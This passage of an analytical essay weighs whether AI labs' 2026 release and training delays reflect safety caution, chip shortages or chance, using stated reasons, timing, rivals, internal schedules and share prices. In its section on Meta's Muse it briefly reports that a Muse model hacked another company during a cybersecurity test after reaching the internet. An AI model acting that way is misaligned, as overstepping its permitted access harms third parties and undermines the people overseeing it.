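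Calvin included the change in his list of complaints, and Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. A reasonable argument for the change is that a lab that pauses alone while less careful rivals catch up may not make anyone safer. But that argument depends on how much ground a lab loses by pausing, which nobody has measured well. Calvin's list also includes a comment from Anthropic later in the year that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's footnote about companies that aren't leading.

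The new rule will also make the evidence harder to interpret. If a lab pauses only when it is well ahead, its pauses will coincide with success, and people who look at its position will conclude that pausing is harmless. But leads tend to shrink, because followers copy the leader and good luck runs out, so people who look at how the lab's position changes after a pause will conclude that pausing sets the lab back. People could reach either conclusion even if the pause had no effect on the lab's position.

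Fewer labs will pause when they are behind. Such pauses would best test whether a trailing lab can be careful without falling too far behind, and if labs avoid them because they believe it can't, that belief will go untested.

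## Which evidence could separate the explanations

Most people who want to know why a lab is late have to rely on the lab's own explanation. Its managers know the most about the delay, but they would rather seem careful than short of chips. If caution did cause the delay, rivals gain by telling investors that the lab has run out of chips.

A lab's stated reason for a delay is weaker evidence the more often labs would give that reason when it was false. Suppose a lab that delays a model for safety says so 95% of the time and blames a chip shortage the other 5%. A lab that delays a model because of a chip shortage admits it 40% of the time and cites safety the other 60%. A reader who considers the two explanations equally likely should become 61% confident in the safety explanation if the lab cites safety, and 89% confident in the shortage explanation if it cites a shortage. These percentages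 are invented, but citing a shortage is probably stronger evidence than citing safety, because few companies would claim a shortage they don't have.

A rival's explanation is even weaker evidence. If OpenAI would tell investors that Anthropic lacks chips whether or not that was true, its saying so is no evidence of a shortage.

A company may also stress different things to different audiences. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, about the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, concluded that the company was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and that it would not slow down on its own. Five weeks later, Amodei announced a delay that no other lab had to match and called it very substantial. Investors generally want to hear that safety costs little, while Anthropic's critics wanted to see it make sacrifices. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next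 AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers who had broken with the company.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, citing the risk of hacking. Some observers suspected that the company lacked the chips to serve such a large model to everyone.

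The suspicion rested partly on speculation, described by The Decoder, that Mythos was the first model with ten trillion parameters. People based this on Elon Musk's statements that xAI was training a model of that size, and on Nvidia's figures for how quickly its new hardware could train one. Neither source was about Mythos. Anthropic's recent outages were better evidence, since they showed that it was struggling to serve the models it already had.

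OpenAI raised the same suspicion that week in its investor memo, where it also claimed that building data centres early had let it keep up with demand. In the memo, OpenAI mocked Anthropic's caution about buying compute, not its safety work.

Caution about buying compute and caution about safety have to be treated separately, because during 2026 Anthropic became much less cautious about the first and, by its own account, more cautious about the second. In April, it seemed to have ordered too few chips. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that by the time of its prospectus, Anthropic had committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, or nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. Including contracts that were planned or could be cancelled would nearly double the total. In November, Anthropic announced the training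 delay.

Several facts from April could have separated the two explanations for Mythos, including what Anthropic did with smaller versions. A lab can distil a large model into a smaller one that needs far less compute to run. If Anthropic had been short of chips but unworried about hacking, it could have sold a distilled version to everyone almost at once. If it was worried about hacking, it would have held back any small version that was also good at hacking.

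The choice of partners is also evidence. A company rationing chips would tend to favour the customers who paid most, whereas one worried about hacking would favour those who could use the model to repair widely used software, even if they paid little. The limits on those partners' use would also have helped separate the explanations, because if Anthropic had to ration even a small group, it could hardly have served the public.

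OpenAI's later behaviour makes Anthropic's stated reason more believable. OpenAI said it had more compute, yet in August it slowed its Astra model because of possible hacking abilities, and in November it limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers. Worry about hacking can evidently be enough for a lab to restrict a model, but this doesn't show that it was Anthropic's reason.

The date the restriction ended does little to separate the explanations. Amodei says that Anthropic held Mythos back until June, but by then Anthropic was also getting more chips. It had agreed in April to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon from May onwards, and between May and October it made several deals for SpaceX's Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic would have widened access at about that time whether it had been waiting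 for better safeguards or for more chips. The shortage would have looked like a poor explanation if Anthropic had opened Mythos to everyone in April, before the new chips, and safety would have looked much more likely if the restriction had lasted six months after they arrived.

On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, according to itbb in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. If Mythos was one of them, outsiders had little time to see whether Anthropic could meet general demand for it. The essay points out that such a shutdown is hard to tell from a voluntary pause if outsiders can see only that the models are unavailable. It suggests checking whether a pause follows a rule that the lab accepted in advance. This would also help to rule out a chip shortage as the real reason, because a lab that follows such a rule can't cite caution only when it runs out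 of chips.

Anthropic would probably have held Mythos back for some weeks because of the risk of hacking, even with plenty of chips. But we don't know how much of the roughly four-month delay was due to that risk, so Amodei's claim that Anthropic gave up a large part of its lead is plausible but unproven.

### OpenAI's sign-ups and Meta's Muse

In September 2026, OpenAI discussed one slowdown and began another, with different stated reasons. Altman told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other labs, though he thought it might be hard to get them all to agree. That same week, an OpenAI employee announced that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, to protect capacity for existing subscribers who were using Astra. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, called this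 a "double-pause".

OpenAI blamed the halt in sign-ups on a lack of capacity, though it could have presented the halt as part of its new restraint. It had boasted to investors about its compute five months earlier, so the admission was mildly embarrassing, which makes it more credible. The admission also shows that a lab with more compute than a rival can still run short if it has more customers or a more demanding model.

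The two slowdowns may still have been connected. Chips that stop training a model can often serve customers instead, so a lab with too little capacity loses less from a pause in training and may even welcome it. This can't explain OpenAI's two-week summer pause, which came before Astra's release in September. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's safety reason for that pause, which was that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet higher standards for internal testing. The reason for the 11-day pause that began later in September is less clear. If OpenAI used the idle chips to reopen Pro sign-ups, the pause solved a commercial problem as well as a safety one.

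Meta's delay of its Muse model is harder to interpret, because people gave both safety and performance as reasons for it. In September, Mark Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He also suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and a company voluntarily holding back its own model is a convenient example for that argument.

The safety explanation does have a real incident behind it. In August, Meta disclosed that a Muse model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test by the startup Irregular, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta said a misconfiguration had let the model reach the internet. The incident could justify a delay, although fixing the test setup would presumably take less time than retraining a model.

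Comparing the version Meta held back with the one it released would be more informative than either explanation. If the released version was much better at coding but strayed outside its instructions as often as before, Meta probably spent the time on performance. If its coding scores had barely changed but it strayed much less, safety would be the better explanation. Meta could also have had different teams improve both at once, in which case we would need to know which team finished last.

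### When the lag began, and whether it grew

If a lab started to fall behind before it adopted a safety measure, the measure can't have started the decline. Anthropic's revenue growth, for example, slowed from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, Yeni Şafak reports. Much of the slowdown came before the training delay, so the delay can't have caused that part. Mowshowitz lists other possible reasons, including unpopular versions of Claude Opus, customers' problems with how Anthropic retained data from its Fable model, strong competition from Astra and a seasonal dip.

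The test depends on choosing the right date. Anthropic had been moving product engineers to security work since April, so safety work could have contributed to the slowdown in the third quarter, even though the training delay couldn't have. Outsiders often learn about such measures only months later, and a measure can have effects before it officially starts, for example if researchers leave because they expect it.

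A lag also takes time to appear on a leaderboard. If a lab runs short of chips in July, its customers may not notice until December, when it releases a model that should have been better. If the lab also adopted stricter tests in October, the lag will seem to have followed the tests, although the chip shortage that caused it came three months earlier.

If safety work slows a lab, more of it should usually lead to a longer delay. A lab might test a small model for two weeks and release it three weeks late, then test a large one for eight weeks and release it twelve weeks late. Testing could have caused these delays, but the large model also needed more chips, data and repairs, so its size may explain both the longer tests and the longer delay. A better comparison would use two models of similar size, one from before the lab changed its testing rules and one from after.

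Delays can also lengthen safety work. If the chips needed to serve a model won't arrive until June, the safety team might as well keep testing until June. The records will then show a long round of tests and a late release, even if the team could have finished in March.

### What happened to rivals, and after the measure ended

If similar but less cautious labs also fell behind, an industry-wide problem with chips or demand is a more likely cause than safety work. Synthetic control, the formal version of this comparison, works poorly with five labs. An informal comparison can still help when the cause would affect every lab. For example, if all the labs that depend on Nvidia chips are delayed during a shortage, an outsider can suspect the shortage without a statistical test.

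It is hard to find labs with similar resources to compare. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes between contracted capacity and capacity that is powered, permitted and online. Two labs might each announce three gigawatts when one has two running and the other has one. If the lab with less running is also the more cautious, comparing them by announced capacity will make caution look more harmful than it is.

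The labs also depend on one another. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its cloud providers might favour their own competing products, including when allocating computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If Google kept more of its chips for Gemini, Google would speed up and Anthropic would slow down. Comparing the two labs would then make it look as though Google's lesser caution had caused the difference.

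If a lab recovers soon after it drops a safety measure, that is some evidence that the measure was holding it back. But a lab at its lowest point will often improve anyway, and managers worried about falling behind tend to change several things at once, as Google did after ChatGPT. Looking for a recovery can also understate the harm from safety work, because customers who moved to a rival during a pause may never return, leaving the lab behind long after the pause ends.

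A lab's scores can rise sharply when training resumes after a pause, even if the pause did little to slow its progress. Researchers who kept running small experiments during the pause may have many improvements ready for the next model. In that case, someone who looks only at the rise will overestimate how much the pause held the lab back.

### Internal schedules and compute records

The most direct evidence would be a list of everything a model needed before release, with the date each item was ready. Suppose a model was finished on 1 March, the chips to serve it arrived on 15 May, and its safety tests ended on 1 June. The lab could truthfully say that it had been testing the model for the three months before its release. But even without the tests, the lab would have had to wait until 15 May for the chips, so the tests delayed the release by only 17 days. If the chips had been ready on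 1 March, the tests would have caused the whole 92-day delay.

For Mythos, such a list would show when the model was finished, when Anthropic could have served it to the public, and when its safety staff would have agreed to that. Outsiders know roughly when the model was finished and when the restriction ended.

Compute records would show what the lab's chips were doing while a model waited for safety approval. If they stood idle or ran less important jobs, a chip shortage is unlikely to explain the delay. If customers kept them fully occupied, the lab might not have been able to release the model even with safety approval. The records would have to separate training from serving, because a lab can have idle chips of one type and too few of another.

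Internal records can mislead too. Planned dates are usually optimistic, so a model can be two months late even if nothing unusual went wrong. Staff may call a delay a security review because managers readily approve security reviews. If they expect investors or regulators to read their minutes, they may write with those readers in mind. The records also leave out projects that nobody proposed because the safety rules would have forbidden them. Schedules written before the delay are the most valuable records because nobody yet had a reason to explain it.

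### Who could supply the records

Embedded outside evaluators are the most promising source of evidence, because they can see documents that a lab would never publish. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, recommends similar steps across the industry. An evaluator who saw a training run's schedule in December could check in June which step had delayed the run. But their job is to assess safety, and they may not want to investigate why a company is losing customers. Anthropic could also forbid them to publish commercially sensitive dates.

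METR has already shown that outsiders can use this kind of access to measure a lab's pace. According to WPXI, it used internal data and staff interviews to find that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in a year. Repeating the study in 2027 could show whether that pace fell during the training delay. Since the data include unreleased models, METR wouldn't have to wait for a product launch. But the researchers attributed much of the earlier speed-up to help from AI, so a later slowdown could instead mean that this help had reached a limit.

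Anthropic's prospectus makes some of the same information public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its pages describe risks. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow it down and that pauses could delay revenue. *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) quotes its warning that it might have to withdraw or retrain models already in use "at significant expense".

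Anthropic listed just as many dangers from compute. It depends on chips made in Taiwan, where a natural disaster or a conflict with China could interrupt supply. If demand falls short, it must still make many of its payments for computing capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Anthropic also warned that its public positions on safety could provoke a backlash, and that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all.

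Anthropic also warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could harm its brand and finances, so it told investors they could lose money from either too much caution or too little. Whatever goes wrong in 2027, someone will be able to find a warning in the filing that matches it. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

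A statement that something has already happened is more useful than a warning. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to strengthen protection against theft of model weights. However, no regulator had confirmed this. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the filing's "accuracy or adequacy".

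It's also unclear whether this was the same delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes it as a pause before Anthropic continued the training process, which suggests it was already over or nearly over. Amodei spoke of moving pretraining from November to January, and gave better alignment as a reason alongside security. If the two delays are separate, they total more than ten weeks. Anyone measuring the effect of Anthropic's caution in 2027 will need to know whether there was one delay or two.

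As a listed company, Anthropic will also have to publish quarterly accounts, which should show how much it spends on compute and whether it is running out of money. Running out seems unlikely for now, since Mowshowitz reports that it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. The accounts probably won't show how many chips it used for training or when a model was ready.

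### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Investors had a financial reason to judge the delay carefully, but even if they were reacting to it, the share price shows only what they expected it to cost, months before anyone could know.

Investors may also have bought shares because of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that the rumours had spread over the weekend, and they might have led investors to think the company's models were more capable than they had realised. On 1 December, Anthropic said it had found a way to undo one type of encryption, though without practical consequences for today's security systems, according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*. Index funds were also buying that day because MSCI was adding the stock.

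The timing of the rise doesn't show which news caused it. The shares were up roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so more than half of the day's rise came later. Investors may already have known about some of the delay, if it was the one Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus five weeks earlier. Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals, which investors could have liked even if they disliked the delay.

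Economists usually judge an unusual price move against months of ordinary ones. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, so nobody could say what an ordinary move was.

Even if the delay reduced Anthropic's value, the loss might have been too small to see in the share price. If the delay pushed all of the company's future profits back by six weeks and investors discounted those profits at 10% a year, its value would fall by about 1.1%. If other news had pushed the shares up by 16%, they would still have risen by almost 15% after investors subtracted that loss in full. The loss would be larger if customers moved to rivals permanently, but we can't tell from one day's price whether investors expected that.

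### What to look for in 2027

Anthropic's delayed training run is a chance to apply these tests before anyone knows the result. The first step is to work out when the delay could start to matter. If pretraining takes twelve weeks and further training and testing take eight, as in the earlier example, a model started in late November 2026 would have come out in mid-April 2027, and one started in early January will come out in late May.

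On this schedule, the pretraining delay can't explain any lag in new models before mid-April. Anthropic's decision to move staff to safety work could, because those staff would otherwise have been improving its current models. A lag that appears in April and mostly disappears after the new model comes out would fit the delay well. A lag that continues into the autumn would need another cause, or at least a reason why six weeks had turned into many more.

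| What to check | If safety overhead is the cause | If a shortage of compute is the cause | If it is mostly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the lag | From about mid-April, or earlier in work that lost staff | When promised capacity arrives late or demand outgrows it | At any time |
| Size of the lag | About six weeks, and longer if Anthropic extends the delay | Depends on how many chips are missing | Varies from one measure or model to the next |
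| Pretraining run | Chips ready before the safety staff approve it | Starts late or runs slowly for lack of chips | Starts and runs as planned, but the model disappoints |
| Service to customers | No unusual limits | Outages, usage limits or closed sign-ups | No unusual limits |
| Rivals | Those that didn't pause gain most | Those with the same suppliers fall behind too | No clear pattern |
| Afterwards | Gap narrows once the delayed model is out | Gap narrows once more chips are running | Next model does better without a change in policy or chips |

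Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would test whether more delay produces more lag. If the delay grew from six weeks to twelve and the lag roughly doubled, that would favour safety overhead as the explanation. But if Anthropic extended the delay while a data centre was running late, the extension would be as ambiguous as the Mythos restriction.

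Anthropic expected to have all of the new SpaceX capacity by December 2026, according to Hindustan Times, so by waiting until January it may have more chips for the run than it had in November. Suppose pretraining would have taken twelve weeks on the chips available in November but takes nine on those available in January. The run would start six weeks late but finish only three weeks late. If Anthropic had planned to wait for the new chips anyway, the safety decision might not have delayed the run at all. A schedule from before the decision would show whether Anthropic had planned to wait.

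Public leaderboards probably won't be precise enough to detect a six-week delay, which is only about 1.6 points at the pace of progress Epoch AI reports. At the faster pace METR found inside Anthropic, the same delay would be 3.3 points. METR or an embedded evaluator would therefore have a better chance than outsiders of detecting it, especially if they could compare models at the same stage of training.

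Revenue will be a poor measure of capability. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so a late model could reduce sales quickly. But Anthropic can keep improving and selling models based on earlier pretraining. It also cut the prices of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a much larger cut in July. Further price cuts, cheaper open models or the dispute with the Pentagon could reduce its revenue in 2027 even if the training delay had no effect.

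Several weak observations can add up to fairly strong evidence if they support the same explanation. Suppose Anthropic falls behind, and someone initially thinks that safety overhead, compute and chance are equally likely to be the main cause. They then learn that the lag started in the six weeks after mid-April and disappeared soon after the new model came out. The table below gives invented probabilities that each cause would produce those observations.

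| Main cause | Lag starts in that window | Lag soon disappears | Probability of the cause after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety overhead | 70% | 60% | 75% |
| Compute | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Chance | 20% | 50% | 18% |

The recovery alone would raise the probability that safety overhead caused the lag only from 33% to 46%, because many lags due to chance also disappear. The recovery and the starting date together would raise it to 75%, assuming the two observations are independent once the cause is known, which is only roughly true. If Anthropic had also limited customers' use throughout the spring, compute would become a more likely explanation again.

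Even strong evidence that the six-week delay slowed Anthropic wouldn't show that Anthropic fell behind because of it. The delay could account for all of a five-week gap with the leader in September 2027, but less than a third of a 20-week gap.
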